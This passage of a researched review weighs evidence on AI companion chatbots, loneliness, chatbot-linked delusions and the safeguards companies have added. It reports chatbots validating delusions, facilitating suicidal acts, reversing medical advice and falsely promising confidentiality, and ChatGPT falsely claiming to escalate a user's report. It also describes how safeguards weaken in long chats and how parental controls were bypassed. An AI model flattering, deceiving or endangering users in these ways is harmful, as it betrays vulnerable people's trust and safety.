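Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, looked for a longer-lasting effect. They randomly assigned first-semester university students to text a randomly chosen fellow student, text a supportive chatbot called Sam, or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), 296 students took part, and the researchers had expected Sam to help about as much as the fellow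 student. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a student and by about 2% among those who texted Sam, 404 Media reported. It also fell by about 2% among those who kept a journal.

De Freitas objects that the students in the human pairs had met briefly beforehand, and that it is unclear whether Sam could remember earlier conversations. Sam also ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model that is now well out of date. A fellow first-year can also become a friend, come to lunch or introduce someone to other people, but that may be why texting one helps, so it explains the result more than it undermines it.

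Over two weeks, Sam did no more for the students' loneliness than writing a sentence a day in a journal. This is a bigger problem than the comparison with student pairs for the argument that chatbots help people with nobody else to talk to, because a housebound man can keep a journal even though he can't be paired with a fellow student. He might still prefer the chatbot because it can comfort him when he needs it.

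Before these trials, defenders often cited a survey, published in 2024 by Maples and colleagues, of students who used Replika when it ran on GPT-3. The survey is now mostly of historical interest. De Freitas recounts that about 3% of the users said the app had helped prevent them from taking their own lives. If even a few of them were right, they benefited enormously. But the survey had no comparison group, and it could not include people who had already left Replika because it made them feel worse.

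Chatbots built specifically for mental health have better evidence behind them. In a six-week study of college students that De Freitas describes, those assigned a wellness-oriented companion ended up less lonely, with better wellbeing and a stronger sense of connection to their university, than those who were not. In 2025, researchers at Dartmouth College published a four-week trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot they had developed. The 210 adults in the trial had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at risk of an eating disorder. Symptoms improved more among those who used Therabot than among those on a waiting list.

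Both studies compared the chatbot with no treatment, which is an easy standard to beat. Sam might also have appeared effective if Li and her colleagues had compared it only with students who did nothing. In the Therabot trial, staff monitored the messages and could step in, which would be difficult for a company with hundreds of millions of users. A company that sells a flirtatious companion also can't cite results from a chatbot that clinicians designed to treat depression as evidence for its own product. Still, the studies suggest that people can benefit for several weeks from a carefully built chatbot, which supports the critics' claim that better designs were possible.

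### Following users for a year

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months. People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use social chatbots more four months later, and people who had increased their chatbot use tended to feel more isolated at the next survey.

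Knowing which change came first makes it harder to explain the results entirely by lonely people choosing chatbots, but it doesn't rule that out. A man who is slowly losing touch with his friends might start chatting more before he notices how isolated he has become. Folk and Dunn asked about breakups, moves and other major events partly to deal with this problem. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that such events were not followed by more chatbot use, which counts against the simple explanation that a breakup leads people to chatbots. But a survey can't ask about everything, and only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four rounds.

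The result also depended on how the researchers measured loneliness. They found an effect in both directions when they used a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt disconnected later used chatbots more, but people who used chatbots more did not later feel significantly less connected. Folk told 404 Media that the effects were small and warned against calling them a "spiral", although he thought they suggested a negative feedback loop.

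In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a group closer to the one critics have in mind. They surveyed 1,182 adult Character.AI users in the United States, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so at the follow-up. Sustained use, using the chatbots for companionship and confiding in them were each associated with lower wellbeing.

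Zhang and colleagues suggest that chatbots take up time that people would otherwise spend with each other. To estimate how much this matters, they multiply two associations, each measured in standard deviations. Let d be the link between intensity of chatbot use and time spent with people in person, and b the link between that time and wellbeing. Then:

indirect effect = d × b ≈ −0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

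A user whose chatbot use is one standard deviation more intense than another's would have wellbeing about a fiftieth of a standard deviation lower by this route, which is a very small difference for any one person.

The calculation also assumes that chatbot use reduces time with people. The researchers measured time with people only in the second survey, together with current chatbot use, so the influence could run the other way. Someone with fewer people to see may talk to Character.AI more.

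Almost two-thirds of the original participants did not return, mostly because they no longer used the website where the researchers had recruited them. Those who returned had started with lower wellbeing but had used the chatbots less intensively. Zhang and colleagues corrected for such differences where they had measured them. About a quarter of those who returned had stopped using chatbots altogether, so evidently many people can stop, though the survey doesn't show how hard they found it.

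### Who benefits and who is at risk

Many experiments have found that people rate an AI's sympathetic messages more highly than those of other humans. Shi and colleagues found that this depends on whether people wanted to talk to an AI. In their five-minute conversations, people rated the AI clearly above a human partner only if they had chosen the AI. Those who had asked for a human and got an AI were more satisfied than people who talked to a human, but they did not find the AI significantly more empathetic or enjoyable. Another AI model scored the AI's messages as about equally empathetic in both cases, so the difference was probably in how people received them.

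People who want a chatbot's support seem to get more out of it, which gives some support to defenders who appeal to user choice. But this doesn't support a clinic or employer replacing human help with a chatbot for people who would prefer a human.

Studies disagree about vulnerable users. Guingrich and Graziano compared 31 Replika users who were lonelier, less confident or in worse mental health with 47 less vulnerable users, and found no difference in how much they thought the chatbot had affected their social lives. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* reports that researchers who surveyed Character.AI users fear a vicious circle in which people with few social ties use companions intensely and then see even less of other people. Both could be right, since three weeks with an assigned app may do little to a lonely person, but seeking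 out a companion and keeping it for a year may affect them quite differently. However, the fear rests on a correlation, and a group of 31 is too small to be conclusive.

How people see the chatbot seems to matter, as well as how lonely they are. In the Replika trial, people who began with a stronger wish for company saw more humanlike qualities in the chatbot. Those who saw more of these qualities thought it had affected their relationships more, usually for the better, but their social health scores did not reflect this. In the MIT trial, people who trusted ChatGPT more and found it more socially attractive were more emotionally dependent on it. The users happiest with a chatbot may therefore overlap with those most at risk, which makes satisfaction ratings a poor test of safety.

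Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, found a similar pattern in a single survey of 467 adults who used AI socially. They sorted these users into five groups, from those who treated AI as a tool to those who had an intimate bond with it. People with closer bonds felt much more cared for and connected, but loneliness differed only slightly between the groups. A single survey can't show how lonely the people with intimate bonds would have been without them.

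The product probably matters too. In a similar study that De Freitas describes, ChatGPT users ranked their assistant below all their human relationships, whereas the Replika users felt closer to their companion than to their best friend. Results from a month of ChatGPT use may therefore not apply well to companion apps, although some of the difference in closeness may arise because people who want a close bond are more likely to choose Replika.

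These studies tested adults or university students. They offer little reassurance about 13-year-olds, for whom the charge of recklessness is strongest.

### Why a month can't settle years of use

The minimum use in the Replika trial was ten minutes a day for 21 days, or three and a half hours in total. The people whose answers Sahandi and Banks analysed spent more time than that with AI companions each week, about five and a half hours, and had had the companion they described for 19 months on average.

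Harm to human relationships could also develop slowly. Friends don't stop inviting someone out after she stays in for a month to talk to a chatbot, but they may after a year. If her friendships fade, the chatbot becomes harder to give up, so the two halves of emotional dependence may develop together long after a trial has ended.

A small trial can also miss an effect that is rare. If one user in a hundred became emotionally dependent within three weeks, a group of 78 would have a 46% chance (0.99 to the power of 78) of including none of them. Even if it included one, that person would barely change the average. With 100 million users, the same rate would mean a million dependent people. The trials so far suggest that ordinary use is unlikely to make most adults lonely or dependent quickly, but they can't rule out serious dependence in a small minority.

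The products have also changed, so the MIT trial's results apply to a version of ChatGPT that nobody uses any more. The trial took place before OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations, and before the April 2025 update that made it more flattering.

Researchers can't easily run a trial that lasts for years. Many people in the comparison group would start using chatbots on their own, and it would be hard to justify assigning lonely people to something that might make them lonelier. Researchers could instead pay heavy users of companion chatbots to stop for a few months. But users often grieve when they lose a companion, so results from the first weeks would make the chatbot seem better for them than it was. The researchers would have to wait until the grief had passed to measure the effects of stopping.

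Companies could get better evidence more easily than anyone else. When OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory, it could have given the feature to a random half of a group of volunteers, made the other half wait six months, and asked both halves about their friendships and whether they had tried to use ChatGPT less. This would have been a small change to the staged releases that OpenAI already defends as a way to learn about risk.

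## How common severe harm is

Trials are too small to measure rare harms, but companies can observe far more people. In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress in a given week.

### OpenAI's estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these rates:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week, out of 800 million |
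|---|---|---|---|
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes vaguer signs) | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |

The last column multiplies each rate by the roughly 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time, so a rate of 0.15% gives 1.2 million people. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* gives the same totals. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the psychosis and mania figure at about 490,000, which corresponds to 700 million users. The three groups add up to 2.96 million, but OpenAI says they overlap, so they could include as few as 1.2 million different people.

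ChatGPT now has about 1.2 billion weekly users. At the same rates, the first two groups would each include 1.8 million people and the third 840,000, but the rates may have changed because OpenAI has since changed its models and gained hundreds of millions of users.

To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of conversation looks like and asked outside mental health experts to review them. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, OpenAI's safety team analysed a statistical sample of conversations, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI admits that its system must produce some false alarms to catch enough real cases, but doesn't give a number in its post.

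Even a few false alarms matter when the condition being counted is rare. Suppose 50 of 100,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania, and the software flags 40 of them, misses ten and wrongly flags 30 other users. It would count 70 people, or 0.07%, when the true rate was 0.05%. Software also can't detect suicidal thoughts in users whose chats show no sign of them. The true rates could therefore be higher or lower, and OpenAI warned that its estimates might "change materially".

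Newer company publications are less useful for estimating how common severe harm is. Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users* reports how often Claude responds appropriately in tests, which doesn't measure how many of its users are in distress. In May 2026 OpenAI still described moments when a user is at risk as "rare but important".

### People in distress and people harmed

OpenAI's figures are counts of people who showed signs of distress while using ChatGPT, whether or not ChatGPT caused it. Someone who tells ChatGPT that she is planning suicide may have been planning it for weeks, and she is counted once whether it talks her out of it, makes no difference or makes things worse. The figures also leave out some people whom ChatGPT did harm, such as someone who became delusional while using it and is now in hospital without a phone.

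The attachment figure comes closest to measuring harm. OpenAI looked for signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of users' relationships, wellbeing or obligations, which resembles emotional dependence. But like the surveys of loneliness, the figure can't show whether the attachment or the users' problems came first.

Comparing these figures with rates in the general population helps only a little. In a US government survey for 2023, about 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. To compare this with a weekly figure, we need to know how long such periods last:

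share in a given week ≈ yearly share × length in weeks ÷ 52

About 0.03% of adults would be planning suicide in any given week if the planning lasts one week, 0.16% if it lasts six weeks, and 0.35% if it lasts three months. OpenAI's 0.15% is within this range. But ChatGPT's users differ from American adults in age and country, and many suicidal people would never mention it to a chatbot. The comparison gives no sign that suicidal planning is unusually common among ChatGPT users, but it can't rule out that ChatGPT makes some of them worse.

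The World Health Organization estimates that schizophrenia alone affects about 0.3% of people, four times OpenAI's figure for psychosis and mania together. The difference isn't evidence that ChatGPT protects anyone, because many people with schizophrenia are well most of the time, and those who are unwell may not use ChatGPT or may not show signs of illness there.

The estimates do show how many vulnerable people ChatGPT reaches. If it responds badly to suicidal users, that could affect about a million people a week.

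### Cases from reporters and a support group

*The New York Times* found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT (Hill and Valentino-DeVries). Nine went to hospital and three died. An accountant in New York came to believe he lived in a computer simulation, and a recruiter in Toronto came to believe he had invented a formula that would break the internet.

These cases show that ChatGPT can encourage a delusion for weeks, but not how often this happens, because reporters look for striking stories rather than a representative sample of users. Nine of the 50 crises ended in hospital, but that doesn't mean 18% of all such crises do, because newspapers are less likely to report milder ones.

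In January 2026 the *Times* published the experiences of more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists, and they were overwhelmingly negative, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026). Therapists see people who are already in trouble, and someone a chatbot helped through a bad month may never have needed an appointment.

The largest collection of cases comes from the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say chatbots harmed them or someone close to them. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports submitted through the group's website, about half by the users themselves and the rest mostly by relatives and partners. Clinicians judged that 102 of the reports described delusions, and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50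 of those. Of all 185 reports, over half mentioned social isolation, a third mentioned the breakdown of a relationship, a sixth mentioned the loss of a job, and four described a suicide.

The most common delusional theme was that the AI was conscious, but the form for relatives included a direct question about this, which may have raised the count. The reports were also hard to interpret. The two raters agreed in only 71% of cases on whether delusions were present, and a third clinician settled their disagreements.

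Where people gave a date, the harm mostly began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that OpenAI released its most sycophantic update and extended ChatGPT's memory during this period, but that chatbot use was growing anyway. The form also opened in August 2025, so people may just have reported recent experiences. Morrin and colleagues call their results "preliminary signal detection" and say the results are not evidence of how common such harm is or what causes it.

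Chat logs are better evidence of what a chatbot said because they don't depend on anyone's memory. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined conversations that users submitted and found many instances in which a chatbot responded to suicidal or violent thoughts by facilitating the act. Conversations in which chatbots used certain conversational tactics were twice as long, though people may talk for longer because they are becoming unwell. These users were not a representative sample either.

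### Delusions linked to chatbots

The press calls these cases "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions. Mania is a state of extreme energy and confidence that can also include delusions.

The most worrying case reports concern people with no history of mental illness. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties, with no personal or family history of mental illness, who began using ChatGPT heavily for his master's thesis and then for advice on self-development. Within eight weeks he believed that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs. Seven months after leaving hospital, he had no symptoms and was working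 full-time.

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 26-year-old woman who also had no previous psychosis or mania. Other cases have a more obvious cause. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man whose mania followed substance use and whose chatbot contradicted medical advice.

Even the student's case doesn't prove that ChatGPT made him ill. Mania often first appears in people's twenties, and someone in its early stages may stay up all night writing to a chatbot, so his heavy use could have been a symptom. Some people would also become ill while using a chatbot by coincidence. Hannah Jongsma and colleagues, who pooled studies from many countries in 2019, estimated about 27 new cases of psychotic disorder per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, there would be more than 200,000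 new cases a year among 800 million people even if chatbots had no effect.

Hospital records give a better idea of how often doctors notice a link. In Denmark, Østergaard's group searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". PsyPost's *AI and mental health* reports that 126 patients' notes contained such words. Two researchers read the notes and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of the patients, 11 of whom had worsening delusions. Other patients used chatbots in ways that might have helped, such as understanding their symptoms. Østergaard calls the 38 "the tip of the iceberg", according to Aarhus University's *New research*, because the search could find only what staff had written down. The researchers say they have not shown that chatbots caused the harm.

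Zachary Bergson and colleagues did a larger search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Of the 215,712 people who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026, 28 (0.013%) had psychosis that the researchers linked to chatbot use, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. An earlier version of the paper, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, reports that 17 other patients with psychosis had used AI in a neutral way.

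The Danish rate of possible harm, 0.07%, is five times Vanderbilt's, but it includes problems such as suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. The Danish rate for worsening delusions alone, found in 11 patients, is 0.02%, fairly close to Vanderbilt's. None of these rates applies to chatbot users in general, because the researchers searched only psychiatric patients and didn't know how many of them used chatbots.

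The Vanderbilt team sorted its 28 cases using a scheme by the Harvard psychiatrist John Torous and colleagues. A chatbot is a *catalyst* if it sets off a psychosis in someone with no history of it, an *amplifier* if it worsens an existing one, a *co-author* if it helps develop a delusion and encourages the person to act on it, and an *object* if the delusion is about the chatbot. The chatbot was an amplifier in 64% of the cases, an object in 21%, and rarely a catalyst.

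Torous expected a wave of such patients at his clinic but says it never came. In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), he calls psychosis set off by chatbots "very rare" and warns that press reports may leave out details such as a family history of schizophrenia. The Vanderbilt researchers, however, began their study because they were seeing more patients with delusions about AI.

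If chatbots usually amplify existing problems, they may cause few new illnesses and still do serious harm. Someone becoming suspicious of the neighbours might recover quickly if friends gently disagree, but end up in hospital if a chatbot agrees every night. At Vanderbilt, 61% of the patients with chatbot-linked psychosis were in their first episode, so a warning aimed at people with a diagnosed psychotic illness would have missed many of them.

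Of the 28 cases, 24 (86%) came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, a span that makes up about 57% of the period. But far more people were using chatbots by then, and doctors had learned to ask about them. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that the evidence on AI-associated psychosis cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. I think the case reports, chat logs and records together give good reason to suspect that chatbots sometimes worsen it, but are weak evidence about how often.

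### Low rates and large numbers

Defenders of the companies can point out that these rates are all low. Altman wrote that there could be serious problems for "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. That would be 40 to 120 million of ChatGPT's 800 million users. Most people prone to such thinking never become psychotic, so this is an estimate of how many users might be susceptible, not how many will be harmed.

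Defenders also argue that nobody counts the people whom chatbots help. Anthropic found that users' tone usually became more positive during conversations with Claude about personal matters, which it took as a sign that Claude doesn't reinforce negative patterns. This is some evidence of benefit, but a person's tone can also become more positive as they become manic.

OpenAI's published figures don't show whether ChatGPT harms or helps more of the 1.2 million users a week who show signs of suicidal planning. If it pushed 1% of them closer to suicide and drew 5% back from it, it would harm 12,000 people and help 60,000. The figures are equally consistent with 60,000 harmed and 12,000 helped.

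Critics add that many cases never reach a doctor, a reporter or a court. The complaint in Psychiatric Times that companies don't track the harm is now partly out of date, since OpenAI searches conversations for signs of suicide and self-harm. But outsiders can't check its results, and Bengio and colleagues list researchers' lack of access to real conversations among the main gaps in the evidence.

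Nobody has looked systematically for cases of severe harm, so defenders can't treat the small number of confirmed cases as proof of safety. Critics also have no grounds to assume that many cases were missed.

### What a monitoring system would record

Public trackers of AI incidents are a poor substitute for monitoring. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1253*, "Large-Scale Mental Health Crises Allegedly Associated with ChatGPT Interactions", files OpenAI's estimates as a single incident, although the estimates are of distress, not harm. *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), an entry in the OECD's tracker, cites the Danish study and states that chatbot use "has directly led to" worse mental health and suicides, although the Danish researchers had stressed that they could not show this.

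Drug regulators have a better model. They collect reports of suspected side effects from doctors and patients, compare them with the number of people taking the drug, and order further studies when something looks wrong. A similar system for chatbots would need to record:

- how many people use each version of a chatbot, by age group and amount of use, so that a case count can become a rate
- hospital admissions, suicide attempts, job losses and recoveries, from users who agree to share this information
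- the person's earlier mental health, and whether the symptoms or the heavy use came first
- what the chatbot said, and which model and memory settings the person was using
- how often the detection software is wrong
- cases in which the chatbot helped, such as a user who rang a crisis line because it suggested one

It would also have to follow the same people over time. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users who drift towards delusion or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, sometimes after they start sleeping badly and withdrawing from other people. A reviewer who reads one conversation at a time would probably miss this drift.

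Privacy is a serious obstacle, but companies can share some data safely. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let researchers at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation group METR ask questions about samples of about 250,000 conversations each. Claude read the conversations, and the researchers received only summaries and totals. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed. Anthropic also warns that if researchers ask the model to name a problem in every conversation, it will always find one, so the results will overstate harm. The pilot did not follow individual users, so it can't show whether anyone got worse.

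OpenAI could also learn about cause and effect from the A/B tests that it already runs, by comparing how many people in each group show signs of psychosis or mania. For a standard 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.07% to 0.10%, each group would need about

n ≈ 7.84 × (0.0007 + 0.0010) ÷ (0.0010 − 0.0007)² ≈ 148,000 users

where 7.84 comes from the usual statistical thresholds. That is about one in 5,400 of ChatGPT's weekly users in October 2025. False alarms would matter less here than in OpenAI's weekly estimates, because they would occur in both groups.

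## Whether the safeguards worked

Companies added most of the safeguards on today's lifelike chatbots after release, often after a death or lawsuit made the news. The companies' own tests suggest that the chatbots now respond to a crisis much better than before. There is far less evidence that any safeguard prevents emotional dependence.

### What each safeguard does

The simplest safeguard is a notice that the user is talking to a machine, such as the disclaimer beneath every Character.AI text chat. In *No license required*, Hengesbach and Winters (2026) tested the service for two American consumer groups and found that characters posing as therapists also carry a warning that they are not licensed professionals. This warning disappears once the user starts typing. A notice also can't do much if the character contradicts it, and one character's profile described the character as "a licensed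 therapist".

Crisis detection usually has two layers. Engineers train the model to respond with sympathy and point users to help, and a separate program, called a classifier, scores messages for danger and can block a reply. *Helping people when they need it most* (OpenAI, 2025) dates this training to early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's launch. ChatGPT refers suicidal users to the 988 hotline in the United States and to Samaritans in Britain. OpenAI admitted that its classifiers had sometimes underestimated how serious a message was and let through replies they should have blocked. Character.AI added a pop-up with a crisis line in 2024, around the time the mother of a 14-year-old user sued the company over his death. She alleged that its chatbots had offered him no such help when he mentioned suicide.

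In December 2024, Character.AI announced a prompt that suggests a break after an hour-long session, and ChatGPT had break prompts by August 2025. Gambling companies have used similar prompts for longer, with modest results. In a 2015 study of online slot machines, Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths found that a plain pop-up after 1,000 games ended fewer than 1% of sessions, and a more carefully worded one ended about 1.4%. Chatbot users may be easier to persuade. But Character.AI also worked against its own break prompt by emailing Hengesbach and Winters that "Therapy bot sent you a message", with a link back to the chat.

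Companies use age estimation to decide which users get the stricter version of a product. OpenAI began using it widely in ChatGPT in January 2026. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 users are under 18, and that the software correctly identifies 90 of them but also classifies 5% of the adults as children. It would miss ten children and restrict 45 adults, so a third of the 135 restricted accounts would belong to adults. Unless the software improves, a company can identify more children only by restricting more adults.

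OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2025) promised parental controls within a month. A parent links an account to that of a child aged 13 or over, can switch off features such as memory, and gets a notification if the software detects acute distress. The controls work only while the child uses the linked account. Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at *The Washington Post*, got round them within minutes by logging out and opening a new account. In October 2025, Meta announced a switch for turning off its AI characters. According to the messages in New Mexico's lawsuit, its staff had pushed for one more than a year and a half earlier.

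At the same time, OpenAI announced a plan to route some sensitive chats to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. In OpenAI's tests, such models followed safety rules more consistently and were more resistant to prompts meant to get around them. But the routing depends on detecting signs such as acute distress, and someone who chats contentedly for five hours every night may never show any.

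Character.AI took the most drastic step on 25 November 2025, when it closed open-ended chat to under-18s. This removes the risk on that service for children the company correctly identifies as minors, but it doesn't protect those who pass as adults or move to another app.

| Safeguard | Present at launch | Added after public harm | Independently tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not a real person" notice | Yes, in some form, at Character.AI | Extra warning on therapist characters | Characters contradicted it in 2026 tests |
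| Crisis referral | OpenAI dates its training to early 2023 | Character.AI's pop-up, 2024 | Users' chat logs show failures, but not how often |
| Break prompts | No | Yes, 2024 and 2025 | Modest effect in gambling |
| Age estimation | No | Yes, 2026 in ChatGPT | Little public evidence |
| Parental controls | No | Yes, 2025 | A reporter got round ChatGPT's in minutes |
| Routing to another model | No | Yes, 2025 | Mainly OpenAI's own tests |
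| No open-ended chat for minors | No | Yes, 2025 | Little public evidence |

The timing in the third column doesn't prove that a particular case prompted the change. Laws now require some of these measures, but the companies introduced most of them before they had to.

### Why protection fades in long conversations

In an August 2025 post, OpenAI conceded that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks its rules many messages later. Edwards (2025) noted in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* that the post came just after *The New York Times* had reported that Adam Raine's parents were suing the company.

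A chatbot produces each reply by continuing the text of the conversation so far. In the first exchange, it has little to go on except its training and the company's hidden instructions. By the two-hundredth message, it also has a long record of how it has talked to this user, and it is more likely to produce a reply that fits that record. If it has agreed with the user ninety times, it will most likely agree again. Hengesbach and Winters quote an Anthropic researcher who explains that what is natural for the model "is swayed by what's already been said".

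Length would matter even if the safeguard never weakened. If each reply has a 0.5% chance of being harmful, independently of the others, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 200 is

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A test of single replies would give this chatbot a score of 99.5%.

In tests Anthropic published in December 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to about 97% of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, but in only 56% of longer conversations. The newer Opus 4.5 did so in 86% of the longer conversations. These may have been harder in other ways too, so length probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

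Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, read more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, a Toronto recruiter who came to believe that he could break the internet. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), he reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. When Brooks recovered and wanted to report what had happened, ChatGPT falsely told him that it was escalating the conversation inside OpenAI. The tools could evidently detect the problem, but they protect users only if the company runs them on live chats and acts on the results.

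### What outside testers found

Hengesbach and Winters published their tests of Character.AI in January 2026 for the U.S. PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America. One researcher posed as an adult with anxiety and depression who was unhappy with their antidepressants and psychiatrist. The researcher held one continuous conversation of roughly 100 to 200 messages with each of five popular characters (four "therapists" and one "psychiatrist").

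Two of the five characters reversed their advice. When the user first suggested stopping the medication, both warned of the risks and recommended talking to a doctor. Later, both praised the user's courage and supplied a plan for coming off the drug. One also said, "Forget the professional advice for a moment." All five promised confidentiality when the user asked, although Character.AI's terms let the company use and distribute what people write.

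Five conversations by one tester can't show how often this happens, and the tester kept bringing up stopping the medication. But real patients do that too, and a safeguard that works only if the user drops the subject offers little protection. The tests also concerned medical advice, so they are only indirect evidence about dependence. A character that sides with the user against a psychiatrist may become more important to that user, but the researchers didn't set out to measure this.

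More recently, in October 2026, the non-profit Common Sense Media called OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" after extensive testing found that it failed in five key areas, according to Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. Common Sense Media campaigns for stronger protection of children, and testers who look for failures will usually find some. But OpenAI had announced its new protections for teenagers a year earlier, and a product made for them should have done better under this kind of testing.

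### OpenAI's improvements in October 2025

OpenAI has published the most detailed evidence of improvement. It compared a GPT-5 model from 3 October 2025 with the version from 15 August, using guides to good and bad answers that it had written with clinicians' advice. OpenAI measured the change in three ways:

| Type of conversation | Acceptable answers in automated tests, August → October | Fewer bad answers in real use | Fewer bad answers than GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians |
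|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50% → 97% | about 80% | 42% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% → 92% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% → 91% | 65% | 52% |

OpenAI measured the results in the first two columns with its own software. For the last column, psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 answers. OpenAI calls these reviewers independent, but it recruited them, chose the conversations and published the results.

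For emotional reliance, the clinicians found a much smaller improvement than the software did. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that bad answers in the automated test fell from 49.3% to 2.4%, a drop of 95%. The clinicians, who compared the new model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations, found a drop of only 42%. Some of the gap may arise because they used different conversations and an older model for comparison. The software's score may also be too favorable, because OpenAI trained the model to follow its guide and then graded it with software that applies the same guide. The clinicians also agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

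OpenAI deliberately chose difficult conversations, so these scores don't show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use. They also depend heavily on which test OpenAI uses. In August, OpenAI said GPT-5 was meaningfully better than GPT-4o at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance, but that August version failed about half the time on the October test.

All three methods grade what ChatGPT writes. In one of OpenAI's examples of a good answer, ChatGPT tells a user who prefers it to real people that it is there to add to the good things people offer, not to replace them. This seems better than flattery, but nobody has shown that users who get such a reply then contact a friend. OpenAI would have to follow users over time to learn whether the changes reduced dependence.

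### Judging the whole conversation

Many safety checks look at one message or reply at a time. A user who writes "You're the only one who gets me" once may just be having a bad day. If she writes it every night for six weeks and has stopped mentioning her friends, that suggests emotional dependence, but a filter that checks each message separately can't detect the pattern.

In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding pure role-play. They looked for 14 signs of emotional overreliance, defined as reliance that is compulsive or exclusive or that reduces the user's autonomy. At least one sign appeared in 63.2% of the conversations but only 9.8% of users' messages. Visible harm appeared in 10.5% of the conversations.

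A safeguard that stepped in at the first sign would therefore have interrupted 72 conversations, at least 60 of which showed no visible harm. Nguyen and colleagues recommend responding to recurring combinations of signs, with stronger measures as the pattern worsens. Freely available language models could detect 12 of the 14 signs satisfactorily in at least one set-up, so a company could automate much of this. The sample is less informative about slow changes, because half of the users' histories with usable dates covered a couple of hours or less.

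*Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) tests a simpler method. After every message, a second AI model processes the entire conversation five times and classifies each time whether the user is forming a one-sided attachment. If all five answers are yes, the system blocks or rewrites the reply. It caught all ten such conversations in a set of thirty and wrongly blocked none of the others. When only a majority of the five answers had to be yes, it also blocked six of the ten conversations in which the chatbot merely flattered the user.

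An AI model wrote all thirty conversations, and probably made the attachments more obvious than real ones. Twenty harmless conversations are also too few to show that false alarms are rare, since a system that wrongly blocked 14% of such chats would still have about a 5% chance of passing all twenty. Even a 1% rate would be a problem at scale. OpenAI estimates that about 15 in 10,000 ChatGPT users show heightened attachment in a given week, and at that rate of false alarms the system would wrongly flag about 100 of the others. The system also processes about ten times as much text as an ordinary chatbot.

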